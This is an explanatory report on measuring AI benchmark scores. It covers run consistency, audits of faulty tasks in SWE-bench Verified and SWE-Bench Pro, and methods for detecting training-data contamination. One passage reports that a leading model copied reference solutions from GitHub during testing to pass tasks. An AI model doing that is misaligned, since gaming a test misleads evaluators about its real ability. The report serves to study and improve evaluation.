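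By contrast, changing the prompt and temperature had no clear effect when Epoch tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the benchmark has only 198 questions, and the score varied about as much when Epoch kept the setup the same.

### A weak measurement or a trait of the model

Instability can be a fault of the measurement or a property of the model. If a score depends on the evaluator's choice of judge, users will never encounter that variation, so the evaluator should average over several judges and widen the interval. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails at "end my plan". Averaging over both phrasings would give a more accurate score than testing only one, but it would hide a defect that matters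 to customers.

The right interpretation depends on whether users will encounter the variation. A company that always sends the same tested prompt needs the score for that prompt. The operator of a public chatbot can't control how people phrase their requests, so it also needs to know how much the score varies across phrasings.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an effort to measure instability as a trait, using 14 models, more than 500 benchmark runs and twelve metrics. Rabanser and colleagues' later published version covers 15 models. The metrics fall into four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent can predict when it is likely to fail) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are). The overall reliability score leaves out safety because an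 average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Two of the metrics apply directly to stability:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

prompt robustness = min(score with reworded instructions / original score, 1)

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent passes a task. Suppose two agents each score 60% over five runs. The first always passes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others, so its consistency is 1. The second passes each task in three of the five runs, so its consistency is 0.04. The first agent's developer can find and fix its failures, and its users can learn to avoid those tasks, but the second agent could fail any of the tasks.

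Neither metric is enough without the score. An agent that fails every task on every run has perfect consistency. Prompt robustness counts only losses, so an agent whose score rises by ten points when someone rewords the instructions is rated as robust as one whose score does not change. Because random gains do not offset random losses, noise alone will also push the average slightly below 1.

Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA (165 general assistant tasks) and a corrected set of 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Tool failures and format changes had little effect on most agents' performance, but the effect of rewording varied much more between agents. Consistency was low even though the researchers set the temperature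 to zero wherever the model allowed it.

Over about two years of releases, models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. It may also be partly because weaker models fail more tasks on every run.

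These results come from one harness per benchmark, and Liu and Han's findings suggest that some models could look more or less reliable in a different harness. The results are still a reason to report the spread between runs alongside the average, even when the evaluator has enough runs to estimate the average precisely. Five runs of each task can give a more precise average score, and the differences between them can show how consistently the agent performs.

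## Auditing the tasks and the grading

A score can stay the same across prompts, harnesses and reruns and still be wrong, because a faulty test produces the same error every time. To find such faults, someone has to audit the benchmark by reading its tasks, its tests and some of the models' answers.

### How to run an audit

1. Check the grading software. Each task's reference solution, the answer that the benchmark's makers accept as correct, should pass, and an empty answer should fail.
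2. Choose which tasks to review. A random sample shows how common faults are, while a sample of suspicious tasks turns up more faults for the same effort.
3. Give each task to several people with the right expertise, who judge it independently and before they see any model's answer.
4. Send disagreements to further reviewers, under a rule chosen in advance.
5. Class each fault by whether it rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones.
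6. Remove or repair the broken tasks, rescore every model on the same new set, and publish both scores with a list of the changes.

The first step, grading each task's reference solution, takes little work and can catch many grading errors. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, graded 50 SWE-bench tasks with its own software instead of the official version. That software rejected the reference solution on 23 of them, partly because it could run only one kind of test and some of the projects use another. Without the check, those 23 tasks would have counted as failures by the models. People still have to read the tasks, though, because programmers tend to write the reference solution and the tests together, so the solution will usually pass even an unfair test.

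The sample size in the second step limits how precisely the audit can estimate the share of broken tasks. If reviewers find 20 broken tasks in a random sample of 100, the 95% Wilson interval for that share in the whole benchmark runs from 13% to 29%.

### The hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified before withdrawing its support for the benchmark in February 2026. It ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each selected task, and another team checked every fault that any of them reported.

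The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In about 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the solution. In about 26, the tests were too broad and checked for things the task did not specify. The other 7 had various faults.

One task with a too-narrow test comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to produce diagrams that use the type labels in the code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

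The tests for one task from the mathematics library SymPy check for more than the task asks for. The task describes a single bug, a missing solution to one kind of equation, but the human programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified is broken. OpenAI picked the tasks that o3 had trouble with, and a test that rejects right answers is one reason for a model to have trouble. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If x is the share of broken tasks among the 362 that nobody reviewed, then:

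share of the benchmark that is broken = (82 + 362x) / 500

If the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently are all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If 5% of those 362 are broken, the overall share is about 20%. It reaches 59.4% only if they are broken as often as the tasks o3 did not solve consistently. Reviewing a random sample of the 362 would have given an estimate of how many are broken.

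If no model could pass the 82 broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to measure progress. But the limit isn't strict, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI maintains. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

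In the first review, AI agents examined each project's code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgment. This review classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken.

Five software engineers also reviewed each task. They formed a view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis or a model's attempt, and referred disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. They classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. Their view of what was wrong overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

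Other audits of the same 731 tasks have produced very different counts, mainly because they used different standards. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed only tasks with published evidence of a fault in that particular task, which came to 113. Scale AI's own revision, which Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, for a total of 480. Each task counts once in the table, under the fault that its main change addressed:

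| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the task never states | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Task contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Grading software or environment fails | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Task gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests miss part of what the task requires | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

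The total of 480 overstates the number of broken tasks. In 223 of the repairs, the only specific change was to grading files, often to run only the relevant tests instead of all of the project's tests. That prevents crashes and timeouts, but many of those tasks may already have graded most answers correctly.

### How a model can pass broken tasks

OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is about 587 passes out of 731. If the engineers are right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 587 − 482 = 105 broken ones. If it passed 95% of the sound tasks, it passed about 129 broken ones, more than half of them. If the broken tasks are instead the 200 from the agent-assisted review, the minimum is 56.

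Some of these passes are explained by lax tests, which let incomplete solutions through. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, lax tests were the label engineers chose most often. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with some other main fault, such as a test that is too strict. The agent-assisted review found lax tests in only about 30 tasks, or 4.1% of the benchmark, so at least 26 of the 56 passes on tasks it flagged involved other faults.

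Several things could explain the rest:

- The model may have guessed an unstated requirement, perhaps from the style of the surrounding code. A broken task is unfair but not always impossible.
- The engineers may have been too harsh on some tasks, or a task may have had lax tests as a second fault.
- The model may have known the solution from its training, or found it during the test. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions from the website GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved, and that only 237 of those passes held up once they blocked the site.

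OpenAI does not name the model behind the 80.3% or describe its network access, so we can't tell from the total which explanation matters most. Rerunning the model on the broken tasks without network access would rule out copying, but not memorization.

### Removing or repairing the broken tasks

Once auditors have a list of broken tasks, they can recalculate a score without them:

new score = (passes − passes on broken tasks) / (tasks − broken tasks)

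Removing the broken tasks raises a model's score if it passed them less often than the sound ones, and lowers it if it passed them more often. The model with 587 passes could have passed anywhere from 105 to 249 broken tasks, so its score on the 482 sound tasks could be between 70% and 100%. Without the result for each task, a reader can't tell whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

Removing tasks can also change which model is ahead. Suppose Model A passes 396 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Model B passes 386, but 31 of Model A's passes and only 11 of Model B's are on the 82 broken tasks:

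| | All 500 tasks | Broken tasks | 418 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 396 (79.2%) | 31 | 365 (87.3%) |
| Model B | 386 (77.2%) | 11 | 375 (89.7%) |

Both scores rise by at least 8 points, and Model B takes the lead.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) made this calculation for the real leaderboard. Their AI auditor reads each task, its tests and recorded attempts. It classifies a fault as major if it makes the task unsolvable and minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it. Removing the tasks with major faults raised the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 84.1%, and also removing those with minor faults raised their scores to 90.8%. The top three entries kept their places both times.

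Further down the ranking, one entry rose eight places and another fell eight when both kinds of task were removed. Those moves mean little, because the entries in fourth to fifteenth place were then within 0.8 points of one another, too close for the benchmark to rank them reliably.

Removing any set of tasks that models tend to fail will raise their scores, whether the tasks are broken or only hard, so the higher scores are not evidence that the auditor was right. Wang and colleagues checked whether their auditor was just flagging the tasks that agents had failed, and found that it also flagged a fair number that agents had passed, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. The increase from 84.1% to 90.8% is especially doubtful, since by the auditor's own definition an expert could have solved the tasks that were removed to produce it.

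Repairing faulty tasks keeps the hard ones in the benchmark, but evaluators must then rerun every model on the repaired tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and tested 19 agents on both versions. On the trend line for all 19, an agent that scored 70% on the original version would score about 75% on the repaired one. The ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means no change). But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the trend predicted and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them mainly helped agents that could solve hard tasks.

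About 43% of the 28 tasks had faults that appeared only after release, when a website or software package they relied on changed. An audit can therefore go out of date even if nobody edits the benchmark.

Repairing a task can also make it easier than its makers intended. To limit this, Dan and colleagues corrected instructions but did not change a test to fit an instruction, and they discarded most tasks with faulty tests. Each corrected instruction had to specify what the solution should do but not how. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

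In one of the repaired tasks, the model has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample", but a model that followed the instructions would report "Sample.app". No model had solved the task until the instructions said to drop ".app", after which all five systems that tried it succeeded. On the 642 tasks in the new version, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%.

### How an audit can mislead

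An audit of only the failed tasks can correct scores that are too low but not scores that are too high. If a lax test accepts a model's wrong answers, the model appears to solve the task every time. Such a task would not have been among the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's engineers reviewed.

Passing answers deserve as much scrutiny. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 passing answers from five programming benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. For each answer, an AI agent listed what the task required and wrote new tests for anything the answer might have missed. It kept only tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent removed any test that checked for something the task didn't require. Of the 4,487 answers, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

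The lower figure has the opposite bias, because Yao and colleagues did not check the failures for correct answers that the tests had rejected. AI agents made all the judgments, and a solution that missed one rare case counted as a failure, the same as one that did not work at all. But human reviewers have reached a similar result. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions, although maintainers can reject a solution for reasons other than correctness.

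A random sample avoids both biases. *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Claude to rate how well the tests covered each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, then examined 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro in a similar way. Lax tests were the most common fault in the SWE-Bench Pro sample but a minority of those in OpenAI's audit, which drew on models' failed attempts. In one of the 100 tasks, the reference solution mistakenly treated "is not one of" as "is one of", and the tests required the same mistake. Yao and colleagues' method would miss a fault like that, because it relies on the reference solution being correct.

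An audit can also favor the models whose failures it examines. To find faults in SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues studied the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to repair a task that one of those two had failed than a task that some other model had failed. Opus 5 now has the highest score. The advantage from the audit is probably small, since only 39 of the 200 tasks flagged in that round were found through the failures alone, and both versions of GPT-5.6 on the new leaderboard rank below Kimi K3, whose failures were not studied.

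Reviewers' judgments can also depend on what they have read. They may be too quick to blame the test after reading a model's sensible but failed attempt, and an unstated requirement may seem obvious to them once they have read the reference solution. OpenAI's engineers judged SWE-Bench Pro tasks before seeing the models' attempts, but they did see the reference solution. They also reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, and classed 87% of those as broken. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without identifying them would have shown how often the engineers call an ordinary task broken, and given some idea of how many broken tasks the filter had missed.

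AI auditors make auditing much cheaper, but people still need to check what they flag. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues' system had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. That means it flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the system had helped to choose the repairs. When engineers checked the 200 flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, they rejected the flags on 45. Readers also can't rely on an auditor's stated confidence. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents a similar tool, labels its findings "confirmed", "likely" or "possible", but warns that these labels are not calibrated probabilities.

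Auditors' own software can also be wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the bugs in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They changed details of the questions and measured how two models' scores changed. One change was supposed to relabel the answer options, but on two of the benchmarks it never reached the code that questioned the models. The models received the original questions, so their scores could not change and the benchmarks looked stable.

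Another bug made a biased model look very fair. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, the code marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so a model that preferred the stereotype almost every time scored 99%.

Li and colleagues introduced a third bug while fixing an earlier one. Their new scoring code checked only the 50 words or word fragments the model was most likely to write next. On most questions in ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic language, neither of the two permitted answers was among the 50. The code then used the same default answer, and the score again appeared perfectly stable. Li and colleagues noticed the bug only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

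These examples come from one project with two small models, and from audits that change the questions rather than have engineers read the tasks. They don't show how common such bugs are, but none would have been visible in the published numbers. Li and colleagues therefore ask auditors to publish a log of every bug they find in their own work. Each entry would state what false result the bug produced, how it was found, whether it was there from the start or was introduced by a repair, and how much the numbers changed after the fix.

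## Checking whether the model had seen the test

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and fair grading gives an inflated score if the model had access to the answers. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen, because each needs different evidence. The tasks or solutions may have been in the training data, the model may look them up during the test, or the harness may put them in the prompt by mistake. An evaluator can check for lookups and harness leaks by reading the run's records and the harness's code. Exposure in training is harder to check because developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

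| Method | What the evaluator does | What the result can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall probe | Asks for parts of the test that the model has not been shown | The model met that material before | The missing part may be easy to guess |
| Fresh tasks | Compares scores on the old tasks and on new ones | How much too high the old score is | The new tasks may be harder or easier |
| Perturbation test | Changes familiar details of the old tasks | How far the score depends on those details | The change may make the tasks harder |
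| Secret tasks | Tests the model on tasks its developer cannot obtain | A score without prior exposure | Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks |

### Recall probes

The simplest check is to give a model part of a question and ask for the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses two versions. One measures how closely the model's continuation matches the real text. The other gives the model, for example, the first 60% of a question and counts how often the continuation contains the right answer. A model that can answer a question without reading the end of it has probably seen the question before, though the opening sometimes contains enough information for a good guess.

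Qin, Xie and colleagues (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, 2026) avoid this problem by showing the model none of the text they are looking for. They tested four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble" in one case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

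Even this strict probe can give false alarms. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can work out the other. All four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, including two that reproduced little else. A negative result is also weak evidence that a model has not seen the test, because the model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it.

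Recall can also show in how an agent interprets its task. Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to an AI judge, the list for 34 of the tasks included a rule found only in the hidden tests, compared with 6 for the previous model, Kimi K3. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, and Kimi K3.1 Pro stated all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks give such ranges, so the model could have guessed them, and a more capable model may guess better in general. In an earlier audit, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain as guessing.

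Copied code is another sign that a model had seen the test. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents build a program from a specification based on a public software project. The paper measured the share of 12-token sequences in an agent's code that also appear in the original (a token is roughly a word or symbol). For Claude Fable 5, the share was above half on 30 tasks and reached 98.38% on one. Eight other models never exceeded half on any task, so the specification alone does not seem to require that much overlap.

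An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word can use statistical detectors. One detector, LLM Dataset Inference, tests whether a benchmark's text is more predictable to the model than similar text it has never seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this and two other detectors on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Dataset Inference got 28 of 32 verdicts right when the researchers had a closely matched set of unseen text, but it gave false alarms when the unseen text differed in style from the benchmark. For a famous benchmark, an evaluator will seldom have a matched set that the model is certain not to have seen.

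### OpenAI's search for recall on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI automated its probes by having GPT-5 prompt three target models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, its description, the reference fix and the tests. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 could change its approach and write the opening words of the target's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the target had supplied, and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much about the task to the target.

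All three targets reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, supplied the new rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks the models recalled. The same search on SWE-bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This difference suggests that the attacker was not simply giving the targets the answers.

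OpenAI had first suspected contamination because GPT-5.2 passed 31 almost impossible tasks. One of them comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests for this task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions the parameter and places it in about version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark.

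### Why recall does not give the size of the inflation

Inflation is the difference that exposure makes to the score:

inflation = average over tasks of (chance of passing after exposure − chance of passing without it)

A recall probe measures neither of those chances. Suppose a model recalls 100 of 500 tasks and passes 95 of them. If it would have passed 80 without exposure, contamination added 15 passes, or 3 percentage points. If it would have passed only 20, contamination added 75 passes, or 15 percentage points. The probe's result is the same in both cases.

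GPT-5.2's 31 surprising passes account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. The inflation from memory could be smaller than that, because some of these passes may have been good guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

Qin and colleagues marked every recited question wrong to calculate the most that those questions could have added to each model's score. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, this lowered ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 and 1.3. These adjusted scores are not estimates of ability. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100% to 3.66%, although a model this capable would surely solve more of those short exercises unaided. Questions that a model had seen but did not recite could have raised its original score further.

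In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure directly by controlling it. He created 2,048 sets of programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a private fact that a model could not work out from the task. He then trained two copies of each model, one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, so that every task had a result with exposure and one without.

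Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost as large after rewording, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, so paraphrasing a leaked question does not make it safe to use. Exposure does not guarantee a right answer, since the exposed models still failed at least 64% of the tasks even though each fact appeared 64 times in the training data. These effect sizes do not carry over to real benchmarks, because Singh applied the extra training at reduced strength and designed the tasks so that an unexposed model could only guess.

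### Fresh tasks and altered tasks

Comparing scores on old and new tasks comes closer to measuring the inflation. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models did worse on the new problems, which suggested they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little sign of this.

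The difficulty of the two sets has to match because:

old score − new score = inflation + difference in difficulty + chance

An evaluator can check whether the two sets are about equally hard by testing a model whose training data predate both. If the model scores the same on each, they probably are, at least for models like it. The sets contain different tasks, so the evaluator cannot pair the results. As a result, with 500 tasks in each set and scores near 79%, only a gap above about 5 points is statistically significant.

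Researchers can look for signs that a model had seen a test by altering the tasks and comparing its results on each altered task with those on the original. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have done better on the originals because they had memorized them, but the altered tasks may also be harder.

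Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to change only the appearance of SWE-bench Verified tasks. They reworded the problem, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Together, these changes lowered the scores of three models by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model lost 14.4 points, but only on 300 tasks chosen for their strong signs of leakage. Renaming had the largest effect, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points by itself, while rewording the problem lowered them by at most 2.0.

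The renaming also removed useful information. Any programmer can learn something about the code from a name like "QuerySet", but its replacement, "LedgerSuite", is misleading. To test whether the changes made tasks harder for any model, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. That model passed 19 with or without the changes.

This is the right kind of control, but it is small. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its passes on SWE-bench Verified. The same proportional loss from the control's 19 passes would lower the control score by only about 4 points, which is too little to detect reliably with 110 tasks.

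Chen and colleagues also ran a recall probe, in which human judges found clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks for every model. Scores fell by much less than that, as we would expect if the models could have solved many of the recalled tasks without having seen them.

### The router experiment

The experiment in which Song and colleagues checked whether garbled questions raise a model's score has two roles, both played by the same AI model:

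1. A router reads the original question and writes a version of it.
2. A worker sees only what the router wrote, and must answer with a single letter.
3. In the clean condition, one router passes on the question as fully as it can without stating the final answer.
4. In the noisy condition, one to nine routers each delete useful information, reword the rest and add irrelevant material. The worker receives all their versions together.

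The test covered 12 models, all given the same 100 multiple-choice questions. The reasoning is that garbling a question should not help a model that has never seen it. If scores rise, the fragments together may resemble training data closely enough for the model to recall the answer.

| Noisy routers | Models above their clean score | Answers that improved | Answers that worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
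| 1 | 5 of 12 | 112 | 150 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 120 | 145 |
| 3 | 6 of 12 | 138 | 154 |
| 4 | 7 of 12 | 121 | 158 |
| 5 | 7 of 12 | 137 | 135 |
| 6 | 7 of 12 | 118 | 139 |
| 7 | 8 of 12 | 120 | 144 |
| 8 | 10 of 12 | 150 | 110 |
| 9 | 8 of 12 | 180 | 116 |

An answer counted as improved if it was wrong in the clean condition and right in the noisy one, and as worsened if the reverse happened. With one noisy router, more answers worsened than improved, but with eight or nine, clearly more improved than worsened.

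The results also varied by model. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 1 to 7 points above its clean score with every number of routers, while DeepSeek-Chat exceeded its clean score only once, by one point. Qwen3.5-35B exceeded its clean score in five of the nine settings, by as much as 26 points. Song and colleagues conclude that similar scores can deserve very different levels of confidence.

### What else could explain the gains

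Chance accounts for many of these gains. Song and colleagues count any gain above zero, however small. Of the 108 noisy scores, 62 were above the clean score, 38 were below and 8 were equal, which is fairly close to an even split. If all the comparisons were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But each model's nine comparisons share a single clean run. If Qwen3-Next-80B scored a few points too low by chance in that run, all nine of its gains are too large.

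In a typical comparison, about 23 of the 100 answers changed, so the gap had a standard error of nearly 5 points and had to exceed about 9 points to be significant. None of Qwen3-Next-80B's gains were that large. By McNemar's test, 10 of the 62 gains and 13 of the 38 losses were significant. Chance alone would produce only about five significant results in 108 comparisons, so something besides chance both raised and lowered scores.

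Failed replies probably explain part of the gains. Qwen3.5-122B scored zero with three to seven routers, and Qwen3.5-35B did so with six to eight. Even random guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right, so the software probably failed to get usable answers from these models. Qwen3.5-35B's clean score was only 16%, although it reached 42% with nine noisy routers. If failed replies also lowered the clean score, that would explain the 26-point gain without any contamination. These two models account for five of the ten significant gains.

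But the trend remains without them. The other ten models averaged 2.0 points below their clean scores with one noisy router, 4.1 points above with eight, and 2.7 points above with nine.

Restored information could produce that trend. Suppose each noisy router keeps an essential fact 60% of the time, while the clean router keeps it 95% of the time. If the noisy routers omit facts independently, the chance that at least one of four keeps the fact is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%, so the worker is more likely to receive it from four noisy routers than from one clean router. The paper's formula includes a term for this benefit, but Song and colleagues assume the benefit is small and do not measure it.

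**Hints from the routers** could have the same effect. Each router receives the full question, and what it emphasises or leaves out may reveal its reasoning. The worker can reply only with a letter, so any reasoning in the routers' text may be the only written reasoning it has. With nine routers, the worker can in effect follow the majority.

The control that would separate these explanations from contamination is to repeat the whole experiment on fresh questions of matched difficulty that the models cannot have seen. Extra routers would restore information and supply hints for those questions too, but would have no memories to bring back. The evidence for contamination is then:

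(noisy − clean score on the public questions) − (noisy − clean score on the fresh questions)

At the rate of changed answers in this experiment, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power would take about 1,400 questions in each set. An easier additional test is to use nine clean routers. If they raise the score as much as nine noisy ones do, the increase comes from the number of routers, not the garbling.

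Even with a control, the experiment could miss serious contamination. A model that has memorised a question thoroughly will usually answer it correctly in the clean condition, so garbling can only lower its score. DeepSeek-Chat's lack of gains is therefore not evidence that its score is free of contamination.

### Matched controls on an agent leaderboard

Liang and colleagues found that models could name the file that needed fixing up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time on tasks from outside the benchmark, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026). The outside tasks came from other projects, however, and may have been harder for reasons unrelated to whether the models had seen them. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues followed up this finding by comparing benchmark tasks with similar tasks from outside the benchmark.

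To make a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues paired 199 SWE-bench Verified tasks with bug fixes from the same projects that were not in SWE-bench. The two tasks in each pair dated from less than a year apart and had descriptions and fixes of similar size. They made the pairs without seeing any model's answers. They then dropped the 98 pairs in which at least one description named a file to be fixed, and one more pair in which both tasks concerned the same problem.

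On the remaining 100 pairs, each model could name up to three files:

| | Benchmark tasks | Matched tasks | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 points | −3 to 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 points | −7 to 21 |

Both gaps are in the direction that contamination would produce, but both intervals include zero, so the evidence for the leading hypothesis is inconclusive. The study was too small to settle it. Based on GPT-4.1's interval, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 19 points, and detecting a 10-point gap would take about 350 pairs.

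Matching did not rule out every explanation other than contamination. OpenAI had chosen the SWE-bench Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which could make the files easier to find. The models may also have trained on the matched tasks, which were public too, and this would hide some of the effect of contamination.

A second probe asked the models to reproduce the fix itself, and failed for a different reason. Human reviewers found five replies that reproduced part of a fix, but the scoring software flagged only one of them, along with two replies that the reviewers rejected. Yang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion from the probe. An evaluator who had not checked the software might have reported that models rarely reproduce fixes.

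They also examined three routes by which answers can leak in nine benchmark setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They could not rule out any route for any setup, because they did not treat missing records as proof that a route was closed. They confirmed leaks in four setups, all through the harness. These judgments were difficult, and before discussing them, the two reviewers agreed on whether a leak had occurred, and by which route, in only four of the nine setups.

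### Keeping the tasks secret

Keeping test tasks secret prevents most contamination, so evaluators do not have to detect it afterwards. In July 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, launched a programme that uses secret tasks, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST (2026), organisations can supply original datasets that nobody else can access, and developers can submit models for testing on them. NIST runs the tests itself and publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

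The programme began with three tests, all combining text and images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on checking variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. The programme launched with results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in phases to hundreds of tests, and warns in its *FAQs* against expecting results on so few tasks to hold for new ones.

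Because the tasks are secret, nobody outside the programme can read them to look for faults, which is how engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. Readers can see the general test plans and the metrics, but they have to trust the agency and its data providers to find any wrong answers in the key. The agency could let independent reviewers examine a random sample in confidence and publish the number of faults they find. It could also release old tasks once new ones have replaced them.

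Keeping a test secret also does not protect it from people who already have the data. An organisation that supplies a dataset still has its own copy, so if it also submits a model, readers need to know whether it trained the model on that data.

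## Reading a score that someone else published

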